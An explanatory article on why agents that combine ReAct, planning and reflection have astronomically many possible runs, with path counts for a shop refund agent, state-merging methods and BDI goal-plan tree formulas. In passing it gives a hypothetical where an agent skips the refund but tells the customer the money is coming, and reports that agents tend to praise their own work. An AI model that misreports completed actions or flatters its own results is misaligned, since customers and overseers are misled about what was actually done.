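# Combinatorial growth of behaviour in AI agents that combine ReAct, planning and reflection

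## ReAct, plan-and-execute and reflection, and how agents combine them

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so the model can call tools such as a search engine or a payment system, read the results and choose its next step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and gather information. Many agents rely on a few reasoning patterns that researchers described in 2022 and 2023. In ReAct, the model repeatedly reasons, makes one tool call and reads the result. In plan-and-execute, the model lists subtasks, then carries them out in order. In reflection, a model criticises an attempt, and the criticism guides another attempt.

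A combined agent uses two or more of these patterns in one run. Each pattern adds choices, and the choices multiply, so even a small combined agent has far more possible runs than anyone could test one by one. What testing can still establish depends on how each pattern works and where the patterns interact.

### Sampling, tools and context

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A token with score zᵢ gets probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where T is the temperature. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose the only two possible next tokens are "refund" with score 2 and "replacement" with score 1. The program draws "refund" 73% of the time at T = 1, about 81% at T = 0.7 and 62% at T = 2. Temperature 0 means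 the program always takes the top-scoring token.

The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran their main experiments at temperature 0, then drew ten answers per question at temperature 0.7 and took the majority answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, the vote raised accuracy from 58.7% to 73.7%, which could not have happened if the ten answers had mostly agreed with the single answer given at temperature 0.

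A model alone only produces text. The harness is the ordinary program code around it that builds its input, runs its tool calls and determines when to stop. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) summarise this as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness". *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* describes a prototype whose whole loop takes 18 lines. The code gets the next tool request from the model. If the request is "finish", it returns the answer. Otherwise it runs the tool, stores the output and repeats, up to a fixed number of iterations. Larger harnesses add components such as planners, verifiers and retry logic, according to Zhu and Cai (2026) in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. Zhu and Cai study the model, harness, environment and user as one configured system, because changing the harness can alter results even when the model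 stays the same.

The context is all the text the model receives at a step, including the record of earlier steps, so it grows as the run proceeds. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) models each step as two random draws. The model first samples a thought, given its memory and the latest observation, and then samples an action, given that thought. Because the context includes earlier steps, a different thought at step 2 changes the probabilities at every later step.

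### The three patterns on one task

A customer writes that the kettle in a recent order arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent has four tools, which let it look up an order, read the refund policy, issue a refund and send the customer a message.

With ReAct, the model writes a short thought that it needs the order, then requests the lookup. The harness runs the lookup and appends the result, which shows a $40 kettle that arrived six days ago. The model next writes that a deadline may apply and requests the policy, which allows refunds on damaged goods for 30 days. It then requests a $40 refund, sends a message and finishes. Nobody fixed the sequence of these calls in advance.

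*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the pattern by showing a model a few hand-written examples of such runs. In the paper's notation, the context at step t is the sequence of observations and actions so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). The paper enlarges the set of possible actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. A thought is an action from L that extends the context but changes nothing outside the agent. L is unbounded, so the variety of thoughts is too. For question answering, A contained three actions (search Wikipedia, look up a string on the page, finish), and runs were capped at five or seven steps because longer ones did not improve the results.

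With plan-and-execute, the model writes three subtasks before it calls any tool: check the order, settle the refund and tell the customer. An executor then works through them. This pattern grew out of Plan-and-Solve, which had no tools and no separate executor. Wang and colleagues had found that a model told to think step by step left out steps in 12 of 100 arithmetic problems. They instead told it to devise a plan and then carry it out, in a single prompt. Average accuracy over six arithmetic datasets rose from 70.4% to 72.9%. It reached 76.7% when the prompt also told the model to extract the relevant variables and calculate intermediate results, so the plan alone brought less than half of the total gain.

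A plan's weakness is that the agent makes it before seeing the facts. If the lookup shows that the shop refunded the kettle yesterday, the second subtask is wrong, and a plain executor has no step for dropping it.

To illustrate reflection, suppose the first attempt skips the refund call and sends a message that the money is on its way. A reviewer model reads the record, rejects the attempt because it finds no refund, and writes that the refund has to come before the message. The second attempt starts with this criticism in its context. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among three models. An actor makes the attempt, an evaluator scores it, and a self-reflection model turns the score and the trajectory into written advice. The harness keeps the one to three most recent pieces of advice, and the model weights never change.

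On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the advice helped agents with reflection solve more of them, while rerunning the failed questions at temperature 0.7 without reflection solved none. But in their household-task experiments, Shinn and colleagues reset the environment before every new trial. A shop cannot do that, because the false message has already reached the customer and the second attempt has to deal with its effects.

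### One after another, one inside another, and in a loop

*Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) lists 46 patterns for agents and describes ReAct as a foundation for hierarchical planning and a complement to Reflexion. Working systems combine ReAct, planning and reflection in three ways.

The simplest way to combine patterns is to run them one after another. When Yao and colleagues' ReAct agent had no answer after seven steps, the harness switched to a majority vote among chains of reasoning that used no tools. This combination scored 35.1% on the multi-page questions, against 27.4% for ReAct alone and 33.4% for the vote alone. A planner that hands its list of steps to an executor is another example.

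Patterns can also be nested. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that 11 of them layer several basic loops. One of these agents, AutoCodeRover, runs fixed stages such as searching for the fault and writing the patch, and within a stage the model interacts with its tools over several steps. Another, Prometheus, nests its control graphs at least four levels deep.

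The third form is a loop, in which a check sends the run back to an earlier point. After the model edits code, the coding assistant Aider runs a code checker and tests and returns any errors to the model, up to three times by default. Shinn and colleagues built an early combined agent by putting a whole ReAct agent inside their reflection loop. It completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text game over 12 consecutive trials, whereas ReAct without reflection stopped improving after the sixth or seventh trial.

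Agents that use "reflection" can run the check at different points. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), an evaluator scores the record after each action. In *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), the agent reflects at every turn, and each reflection is tied to the subgoals of an earlier plan. The coding agent Hermes checks once, when the model tries to stop. If the model has changed code without fresh evidence that the code works, the harness makes it continue. These three designs allow different sets of runs, so a tester has to read the control code rather than rely on the pattern's name.

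### A customer-service agent with all three joins

The shop's agent becomes a combined agent with a planner, an executor and a reviewer. The planner runs first, then the executor carries out each subtask in a ReAct loop. The reviewer checks the result and can send the work back through the planner and executor.

| Component | Job | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Picks one plan for the request | 10 plans, each with three subtasks |
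| Executor | Carries out each subtask with ReAct, using the four tools | At most five tool calls per subtask |
| Reviewer | Accepts or rejects the whole attempt and criticises what it rejects | At most two retries |

After a rejection, the planner picks again with the criticism in its context, and it may pick the same plan. After a third rejection, the run ends without an accepted attempt. One attempt contains at most 3 × 5 = 15 tool calls, and a run of three attempts contains at most 45. These limits are modest compared with the defaults in Hermes, which allows 90 iterations for one user request, and Google's Gemini CLI, which allows 100 turns in a session.

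### Planning and reflection inside reasoning models

Agents in 2026 still implement these patterns as separate code, though some patterns are more common than others. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined the July 2026 releases of eleven harnesses, nearly all for coding. All eleven use some version of ReAct. The four from model developers (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe) also have a plan mode. Mistral Vibe enforces this mode in code. While planning, the agent can write only to a plan file, and it must pass a review step before returning to normal work. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a separate planner agent that can read the code but not change it, and submits its plan to the user for approval. Separate reflection is rarer. Barbaste and colleagues found that only Aider, among the eleven, builds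 its main loop around it.

Much of the same work now happens within a single reasoning model, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it acts. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) traces the change to OpenAI's o1 and to DeepSeek's R1, whose training rewarded only the outcome and left the model to find its own way of planning. The system in *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) relies on such a model to maintain a plan while it reasons and calls tools. Barbaste and colleagues describe a more extreme case, the coding harness Pi, whose developers deliberately left out a planner, a reflection step and any cap on turns.

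In March 2026 Anthropic published an account of how one agent system's modules changed when the model improved. Its engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran had built a system that wrote applications in short sprints, using a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 made the sprints unnecessary, so he removed them and ran the evaluation once at the end instead of after each sprint. He kept the planner because the generator built less ambitious applications without it, and he kept the evaluator for the harder parts of a build. Agents tended to praise their own work, and he found it easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator self-critical. This is one engineer's experience with a few applications, and stronger models have appeared since, so which modules are needed has probably changed again.

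Moving the patterns into the model does not remove the problem of combined behaviour. If the shop deleted its planner and reviewer and gave the request to one reasoning model, that model would still choose an order of work, choose among four tools after every result, and sometimes start over. Each choice would still come from random draws that depend on earlier draws. The list of 10 plans and the cap of two retries would be gone, unless the harness imposed its own limits. The tester would also lose the plan and verdict that separate components leave in the record, and could no longer run the planner alone on a hundred requests. However, separate components can pass false information from one to the next.

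### Trajectories, behaviours, paths, oracles and coverage

A trajectory is the full record of one run, including its reasoning, tool calls, results and final answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. In the shop's failed first attempt, the trajectory ends with a promise of a refund, but the outcome is that there is no refund in the payment system.

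A path is one possible sequence of choices and outcomes from the start of a run to its end. Each run follows one path and produces one trajectory.

A behaviour is a class of trajectories that the tester treats as the same at a stated level of detail. If the level is the sequence of tool names, two runs that call the same tools in the same order show the same behaviour, even if they word a message differently or one refunds $40 and the other $400. If the level includes the arguments of each call, the two refunds are different behaviours, so a count of behaviours is meaningful only when the level is stated.

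A test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed run was correct. For a refund task much like the shop's, Anthropic sketches an oracle that checks that the ticket was resolved, that the refund went through and did not exceed $100, and that the agent verified the customer's identity, and that uses a second model to grade the tone. Oracles can be wrong. On one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better, and the test marked the run as a failure.

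A coverage criterion specifies which parts or combinations a set of tests must exercise to count as adequate. One criterion for the shop's agent is to run every plan at least once, which takes at least 10 attempts. Another is to run every ordered pair of tools, one directly after the other, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. Both criteria concern only what ran, so the oracle still has to determine whether each run was correct.

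## How many behaviours one combined agent has

In one subtask, the executor of the shop's agent has four tools and makes between zero and five tool calls. The table shows how many behaviours that subtask has at five levels of description, from most to least detailed.

| Level of description | Two runs differ if they have | Behaviours in one subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Any different token | No useful bound |
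| Tool calls with arguments | A different tool or refund amount at any position | About 10²⁰ |
| Tool names in order | A different tool at any position | 1,365 |
| Set of tools used | A tool that only one of them called | 16 |
| Final outcome | A correct refund in one but not the other | 2 |

If runs count as the same behaviour only when their text is identical, almost every run is a new behaviour. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a 100-token thought has 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible wordings, and the sampling formula gives each a probability above zero. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026), which trains models to explore more ideas within one chain of reasoning, faces the same problem. Every point in the chain includes all the text before it, so no point recurs, and a count of distinct points is meaningless until similar ones are grouped.

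The figure of 10²⁰ assumes that the refund tool accepts any amount from one cent to $100, which makes 10,000 possible refund calls, and that each of the other three tools can be called in only one way. Five calls with 10,003 choices each give about 10²⁰ sequences. But the message tool takes free text, so the number of sequences at this level also has no useful bound unless the tester groups messages by meaning.

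Counting behaviours at a coarser level gives a manageable number but hides more differences between runs. At the level of outcomes, a run that refunds $40 without reading the policy counts as the same behaviour as one that reads it first. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many failures are visible only in the trajectory, and say testers should be able to check single tool calls, subtask plans, whole trajectories and the resulting state of the environment.

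No single level of detail for comparing actions suits every agent. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents ten times on each task, measured how often the runs chose the same action in matching situations, and used this agreement to predict whether the agent usually solved the task. Comparing tool names and arguments scored 0.811 on average, and comparing names alone scored 0.794, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a household game, "go to" made up 41–60% of all steps, so the name without the destination gave little information. In a benchmark where agents called 173–227 different functions, names alone predicted success slightly better than names with arguments.

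The level of description also determines whether the count stops growing. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) replayed 1,721 support conversations in which language models played customers with phone faults. The agents sent 18,254 distinct messages, and 99 of the last 100 conversations still added new ones. The record of which checks an agent had made took 2,664 values, and 59 of the last 100 conversations added new ones. The paper then reduced each moment to four facts: the kind of problem, whether it was fixed, anything that blocked a fix, and the next check in a set order. These facts took 69 combinations, and the last 179 conversations added none. The largest count is more than 200 times the smallest, though these counts describe messages and moments, not whole runs.

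### Counting the shop's agent by tool names

For the whole agent, suppose the tester records the chosen plan and the names of the tools in order within each subtask. A subtask with k calls has 4ᵏ possible sequences, so up to five calls give

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365.

The three subtasks run one after another, and any sequence in one can follow any sequence in another. One plan therefore has 1,365³ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁹ behaviours. The ten plans are alternatives, so their counts add up to B ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁰ behaviours for one attempt. A run may contain one, two or three attempts, which gives

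B + B² + B³ ≈ 1.6 × 10³¹.

The counts for alternatives are added, the counts for steps in sequence are multiplied, and retries raise the count to a power. Nearly the whole total comes from B³, so removing both retries would shrink it from 1.6 × 10³¹ to 2.5 × 10¹⁰. Limiting the planner to a single plan would divide the original total by only about 1,000.

Many of these sequences are absurd, such as one that issues five refunds in a row, but the harness as described permits them all. Rules that forbid them help less than one might expect. If the code refused a second refund within a subtask, the 1,365 sequences would fall to 911, and the total for a run would still be about 4 × 10²⁹.

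The count also ignores the arguments to tool calls, the reviewer's criticism, and whether the reviewer accepts the third attempt. It treats every tool call as having one result. If the record also includes whether each call succeeded or failed, each call has eight possibilities instead of four, and one subtask has 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096 + 32,768 = 37,449 behaviours. One attempt then has about 5 × 10¹⁴. Failures have a similarly large effect in older agents built from trees of goals and plans.

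The shop's numbers are exact because its limits are written into the code. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) describes runs at almost the same level, as ordered pairs of action and tool, but notes that an open-ended agent may have infinitely many such paths. For those agents, Bhardwaj estimates the total from the paths already observed.

### The argument against testing every path

The case against exhaustive testing has three premises.

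1. The agent has about 1.6 × 10³¹ paths, even if the tester describes them only by plan and tool names.
2. The agent may act correctly on one path and wrongly on another.
3. One test run exercises one path.

If all three hold, showing by test runs alone that the agent acts correctly on every path would take at least 1.6 × 10³¹ runs. Bhardwaj spent $227 on 7,605 runs of agents in three test scenarios, or about three cents a run. At that price, running each single-attempt behaviour of the shop's agent once would cost about $760 million. With retries included, the cost would be roughly 5 × 10²⁹ dollars.

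The count follows from arithmetic, and a finer description of the agent's behaviour would make it larger. Each run exercises one path by definition. The model's random draws, not the tester, determine which path that is. Some paths are much more likely than others, so many runs would repeat a path taken earlier.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that different paths may lead to different behaviour. If a million paths always led to the same behaviour from some point on, one test could cover them all, and the number of paths would not matter much.

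### Ordinary software has as many paths

A large number of possible paths does not by itself make an agent untestable. Ordinary programs also have too many paths to run them all, yet engineers have tested them successfully for decades. A program that checks 104 warehouse items one after another, where each item passes or fails, has 2¹⁰⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³¹ paths, slightly more than the shop's agent. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) accepts that exhaustive testing is impossible for traditional systems too, and attributes the added difficulty of testing agents less to the number of inputs than to the difficulty of specifying which trajectories are acceptable.

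The warehouse program is testable because different paths lead to the same state. Suppose it stores only how many items have passed so far. After two items, "pass, fail" and "fail, pass" both leave the number 1 in memory, so the program handles the remaining items the same way on both paths. Before the first check the stored number has one possible value, before the second it has two, and so on up to 104. That makes 1 + 2 + … + 104 = 5,460 states. Each state has two possible next steps, so there are 10,920 steps, and 208 well-chosen runs can cover them all. Because each step depends only on the stored number and the next item, these runs test every step that occurs in any of the 2 × 10³¹ paths.

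Tools for analysing programs use this property. In symbolic execution, a tool runs a program with symbols in place of actual inputs to explore many paths at once. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) describes how such tools merge different paths into a single state, typically after an if-else statement or a simple loop, where the resulting states tend to be similar. This leaves fewer states to explore, but the merged state needs more complicated logical formulas, which take longer to solve.

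Model checking automatically examines every reachable state of a system. Clarke's *Model Checking* describes it as a technique for systems that have finitely many states or a finite-state abstraction. Its main obstacle is state explosion. Ten components with ten states each can have 10¹⁰ combined states when they run in parallel, and each further component multiplies the number by ten. Researchers have reduced the problem by representing large sets of states with compact formulas, grouping similar states, and exploring only one order of steps that do not affect each other. With such methods they have verified systems with as many as 10¹²⁰ states, far more than the number of paths in the shop's agent. A count of 10³¹ therefore does not prevent model checking if the system has enough structure for these methods to exploit.

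### Why an agent's paths rarely meet

The shop's agent lacks that structure because its context contains the record of earlier steps. Suppose one run looks up the order and then reads the policy, and another does these steps in the opposite order. Both runs leave the payment system in the same state, but their contexts contain the same two facts in a different order, so the model computes different probabilities for its next token. The warehouse program's 2¹⁰⁴ paths lead to only 105 final values, while different paths in the agent lead to different contexts, so the agent's number of states grows as fast as its number of paths. Bhardwaj concludes that natural language makes the number of states effectively infinite, so nobody can build the explicit model of states that a model checker would need to check such an agent.

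Different contexts need not produce different behaviour, though. If the model calls the same tool whichever fact came first, the two paths are, for practical purposes, the same from that point on. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested this in a small simulated file system. The agent had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone, while background events announced that a file's lock had changed without giving its new value. All events and commands stayed in the context. The files, events and commands were identical in both conditions, which differed only in whether the context also kept the notes the model had written in its earlier replies. In 75 cases the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a later event then locked it. When the small model Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning first, it moved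 the locked file in 10 of these cases without its notes in the context, and keeping the notes raised that to 31.

Reasoning before each action reduced the effect of the history kept in context. In eight-turn runs with this reasoning, only 1.4–2.3% of Qwen3-8B's attempted moves and deletions targeted locked files, however much of its earlier text the context kept. The history mattered again in sixteen-turn runs, where the rate was 4.6% when the context kept only the commands and 1.7% when it kept all the earlier reasoning.

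*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar split when models added up numbers over many turns. The experimenters planted errors in the record of earlier answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models that answered directly, including those with more than 200 billion parameters, did worse the more errors the record contained. Qwen3 models that reasoned first kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong.

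These results support the premise that runs that took different paths may behave differently, but also show that the difference can be small. A tester cannot assume that two runs in the same environment state will continue alike. They may often do so when the model reasons at each step and the task is short, and the tester can gain a great deal by finding out where they do.

### Merging runs after the fact

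A tester can merge states when analysing recorded runs. In one household task, Ma and colleagues recorded 60 actions over ten runs and merged them into 11 states and 14 distinct transitions. The agent began by looking around in five runs and by going straight to a countertop in the other five. In all ten, it later reached the same second countertop and acted identically from there. Ma and colleagues defined a state by the environment and relevant information from the run's history, because an agent that has searched a cupboard is in a different position from one that has not, even if the room looks the same.

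Deciding which differences are irrelevant is the hard part. *Back to the Definition* (2026) offers two methods. One merges states only if the environment's text descriptions of them are identical. The other converts whole contexts into lists of numbers and merges those that are close enough, so the result depends on the chosen threshold. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) relies on experts' rules, such as allowing tools that only read data to be reordered. For the shop, such a rule could safely merge "order, policy" with "policy, order", but not "policy, refund" with "refund, policy", because the second run issued the refund before checking the policy. The paper describes these judgements as hard to automate, since they depend on what each tool does and which side effects it has.

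Merging of this kind assumes that differences in history don't change how the model acts, even though the model still receives the full context. The ten household runs fit this assumption, but they were all successful runs of an easy task. In an eleventh, the agent could have acted differently at the second countertop because of something in its history.

### How far summarising the context restores merging

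A harness can make runs actually merge by giving the model a short record instead of the full context. The model's probabilities depend only on the text it receives, so two runs with the same record have exactly the same probabilities for the next action. If the environment is also in the same state, the two runs have the same possible futures.

Suppose the shop's harness handled one customer request this way. It would record whether the agent has looked up the order, whether it has read the policy, whether it has issued no refund, a correct one or a wrong one, and whether it has sent a message. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. The harness also tracks the plan (10 possibilities), the subtask (3), the number of calls made in that subtask (0 to 5, so 6) and the attempt (3), which makes 10 × 3 × 6 × 3 = 540 positions. The executor would then face at most 24 × 540 = 12,960 situations,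 compared with 1.6 × 10³¹ paths. Each situation would need several runs because the next action is still random, but testing them all would be feasible.

This works only if ordinary code writes the record. A language model that summarises the context will word the same facts differently from run to run, so the paths do not merge. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses short deterministic programs. After each step, a program combines the previous record with the latest action and result, and the harness discards the rest. A search guided by a language model produced a separate program for each of ten families of household and science tasks. The programs cut the model's input by up to 71%, and the agents' success rate was not detectably different from that of agents with the full history (1.7 points higher, with a 95% interval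 from −1.8 to +5.3).

A poor summary can greatly reduce an agent's success rate. On tasks that required heating an object and putting it somewhere, the agent solved 74% of 27 test cases with its full history and 63% with summaries by a language model. It solved only 25% with ACON, a method that also tunes the instructions for summarising, and 85% with the learned program. On tasks with two objects, however, the program kept something close to a list of recent events and cut the input by only 7%, which means that few of its paths would merge.

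Even a good summary changes the agent being tested. Chittepu and colleagues required their programs to preserve success rather than behaviour, since many tasks have several good solutions. An agent with the short record may solve as many cases as before through different steps, and it may fail on different cases. A shop that adopted such a record would have to repeat its tests from the full-history agent.

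Vatsa and Eiers bound the loss from grouping histories. Suppose that, for any move, the lowest expected cost of finishing the task after that move differs by at most ε between any two histories in the same group. Then a policy that chooses its moves by group loses at most 2ε per decision on average, compared with the best possible policy. If ε is a tenth of a customer message and a conversation takes 20 decisions, the average loss is at most four messages. The bound grows with the length of the run, and it is too loose to be useful if the record omits a fact that matters, such as a refund the shop paid yesterday, because ε is then large.

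Their phone-support agent came close to the favourable case. A controller that chose moves from the grouped states, without a language model, solved 90 of 114 test tasks, against 31 for the open model Qwen3.8-27B working alone. Only 2 of 965 test conversations reached a group that was absent from the training conversations. For bug fixing in the mathematics library SymPy, by contrast, the grouped state determined what to do in only 15–22% of the agent's turns, mostly reruns of tests that the agent had already written. Much of the remaining work was writing code, whose correctness depends on the exact text, so a tester cannot merge two runs just because both edited the same file.

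## Why recovery from failure adds most of the behaviours

Two retries raise the shop's agent from 2.5 × 10¹⁰ behaviours to 1.6 × 10³¹. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, an older kind that contains no language model, show the same effect, and their rules are strict enough to give exact formulas. Programmers write a BDI agent's plans in advance, and the agent chooses among them as it runs. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) counted the possible paths through such agents in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*. They expected to find very many, but recovery from failure increased the number much more than they had expected.

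### Choosing from a fixed library of plans

Each plan in the library has a goal, conditions for its use and a list of steps. A step is either an action or a subgoal with its own plans. In one of Winikoff and Cranefield's examples, the goal is to get home. The agent can take the train if one is about to leave, cycle if it is dry and there is a bicycle, or take the bus at any time. If the agent walks to the station and finds the trains delayed, the train plan fails and the agent picks another plan that suits the situation and that it has not already tried for this goal. The goal fails only when no usable plan is left.

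A goal-plan tree lays out these options. Each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, and the agent needs only one of them to work. Each plan branches into subgoals, all of which the agent must achieve in order. To obtain formulas, Winikoff and Cranefield assume a regular tree with d levels of goals, in which every goal has j plans and every plan above the lowest level has k subgoals. In their tables, each of these higher plans also has one action before its subgoals, one between each consecutive pair and one after them, while each plan on the lowest level is a single action.

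Suppose first that the agent gives up as soon as a plan fails. A goal on the lowest level then has j successful paths, one for each plan. One level up, a plan has to achieve k such subgoals in sequence, which it can do in jᵏ ways. The goal above has j such plans to choose from, so it has j × jᵏ = jᵏ⁺¹ successful paths. Each further level raises the count to the power k and multiplies it by j again. After d levels the number of successful paths is

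j^(1 + k + k² + … + k^(d−1)) = j^((k^d − 1)/(k − 1)), for k > 1.

With j = k = 2 and d = 3, the exponent is (8 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 7, so there are 2⁷ = 128 successful paths. The tree contains 62 actions, and a run without failures performs 13 of them.

### What trying another plan adds

The smallest useful case has one goal and two plans of one action each, such as taking the bus and cycling. Without recovery there are four paths, because the agent chooses one plan and that plan either works or fails. With recovery there are six:

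- The bus works.
- The bicycle works.
- The bus fails, then the bicycle works.
- The bicycle fails, then the bus works.
- The bus fails, then the bicycle fails.
- The bicycle fails, then the bus fails.

Recovery has doubled the successful paths from two to four and left two failed ones. For the general case, let each plan have S successful and F failed paths. The agent may succeed with its first plan, or fail with one plan and succeed with the next, and so on through all j plans in any order. This gives

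successful paths for the goal = jS + j(j − 1)FS + j(j − 1)(j − 2)F²S + … + j! Fʲ⁻¹S

failed paths for the goal = j! Fʲ.

For the bus and the bicycle, j = 2 and S = F = 1, so the formulas give 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 × 1 = 2, as in the list.

The numbers grow when this goal becomes a subgoal. A plan with two subgoals performs an action, a subgoal, an action, a subgoal and an action, and it can fail at any of these five steps. If each subgoal has s successful and f failed paths, the plan has

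S = s² and F = 1 + f + s + sf + s².

When s = 4 and f = 2, S = 16 and F = 31. The goal above it has 2 × 16 + 2 × 31 × 16 = 1,024 successful paths and 2 × 31² = 1,922 failed ones. Repeating the calculation once more gives the last row of the table, for trees with j = k = 2.

| Levels of goals | Successful, no recovery | Successful, with recovery | Failed, no recovery | Failed, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
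| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 26 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 614 | 1.82 × 10¹³ |

Recovery adds most of the behaviours because it lets the agent try several plans for a goal in sequence, so every way one plan can fail combines with every way the next can succeed. This adds a term FS, where F is the number of ways a plan can fail and S is the number of ways it can succeed. In the three-level tree, a plan for the main goal can fail in 3,019,651 ways and succeed in 1,048,576. About two million successful paths use only one plan for the main goal. In the other 6.3 trillion, the first plan fails and the agent succeeds with another.

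Recovery adds far more paths in larger trees. With j = k = 3 and d = 3, the tree has 363 actions, and recovery raises the number of successful paths from about 1.6 million to 10¹⁰⁷. With j = 2, k = 3 and d = 4, recovery raises it from 1.1 × 10¹² to 1.8 × 10¹⁵⁷. Winikoff and Cranefield checked their model on JACK, a commercial platform for BDI agents, by forcing it through every choice in two small trees. JACK produced exactly the runs the model predicted, six for the tree with two one-action plans and 162 for a larger one.

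### Why the agent becomes more reliable and harder to test

Recovery also makes success much more likely. Suppose each action fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, and j = k = d = 3. Without recovery, the agent succeeds only if all 25 actions on its chosen path succeed. The chance of this is 0.95²⁵ ≈ 28%, so the main goal fails in 72% of runs. With recovery, the main goal fails only if all three of its plans fail. Each plan fails about 20% of the time, even with recovery inside its subgoals, so the main goal fails in about 0.2³ ≈ 0.8% of runs. Winikoff and Cranefield's exact figure is 0.81%.

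Recovery helps more on larger tasks. With a fourth level, the failure rate rises to 98% without recovery but only to 0.86% with it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* applies the same reasoning to language models that never correct a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, such a model completes a task of about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps in half its runs, which is roughly 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step and 69 at 99%.

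Recovery gives the agent both more paths and fewer failures. In 28% of runs, no action fails, and the agent follows one of the 1.6 million paths it would have without recovery. In 0.8%, every plan for the main goal fails. In the remaining 71%, at least one action fails but the agent still achieves the goal. All of these runs would have failed without recovery, which lets them continue on paths that did not exist before.

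Failed runs become harder to study for the same reason. There are 2.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ failed paths, more than twice the number of successful ones, but only about one run in 120 would fail. Winikoff and Cranefield considered making agents testable by disabling recovery or keeping their trees small. They rejected both because the agents would lose the robustness and flexibility that were the reason to build them this way.

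The reliability figures assume that another usable plan always exists. If there were a 5% chance that no plan suited the situation each time the agent looked for one, the failure rate with recovery would rise from 0.81% to 12.8%. Extra plans therefore help only if they suit the situations in which the earlier ones fail.

### Leaving out runs with many failures

A tester might reasonably ignore the many counted paths in which nearly every action fails. In the two-level tree with j = k = 2, only 8 of the 2,946 paths contain no failed action, 80 contain at most one, and 426 contain at most two. Ignoring paths with more than two failures would remove 86% of the total, and the tester could run the remaining 426 in an afternoon.

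The same idea still leaves far too many paths to test in the larger tree. With j = k = d = 3, Winikoff and Cranefield counted 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful paths on which at most 10% of the actions fail. The limit removes nearly all of the 10¹⁰⁷ successful paths because each failure makes the agent do more, and longer runs can vary in more ways.

### Ordinary programs and a workflow at Daimler

Winikoff and Cranefield also compared BDI agents with ordinary programs of the same size. These programs contain only single statements, sequences and two-way choices, with no loops. When m is a multiple of three, a program of m statements has at most 3^(m/3) paths. A program reaches this maximum when it is a sequence of choices, each among three statements. With 62 statements the maximum is about 7.0 × 10⁹, whereas the BDI agent with 62 actions has 2.5 × 10¹³ paths, counting successes and failures. Typical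 programs have far fewer paths than the maximum. Those with seven statements have 4.4 on average and 12 at most.

In this comparison, only the agent can recover from failure. Without recovery, the 62-action agent has 128 + 614 = 742 paths, far fewer than the program's maximum. The agent's larger number of paths therefore comes from its recovery, and an ordinary program that caught errors and tried alternatives would gain paths too. A large number of paths also does not prevent testing if the paths soon rejoin, as they do in the warehouse program. Covering every branch would take far fewer tests, but Winikoff and Cranefield counted whole paths because a plan may behave differently after a failed plan has changed the world.

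Real agents also have less regular trees than the formulas assume. Winikoff and Cranefield therefore counted the paths in a workflow system from the carmaker Daimler, which had 57 goals and offered a choice of plans only at the bottom of the tree. It had 294,912 successful paths without recovery and between 9.7 × 10¹¹ and 3.0 × 10²⁰ with it, depending on whether each plan contained one action or four. Daimler's developers had specified ten test scenarios, and they reported that it was a major challenge to find conditions under which the system ran correctly in all ten. This is only one application, but it shows that the effect does not depend on a perfectly regular tree.

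### Retrying without remembering what failed

The BDI counts are finite because the agent never tries the same plan twice for one goal. If it did not record which plans it had tried, it could try the bus plan, fail and try it again without end. Even a single goal with one plan that can fail would then produce infinitely many paths.

Limiting the length of paths makes their number finite again, but the number can still be large. Winikoff and Cranefield counted the paths through a tree with two plans. One plan is a single action, and the other is an action followed by the same goal again. With paths limited to 62 actions, this tree has 3.8 × 10¹³ successful paths.

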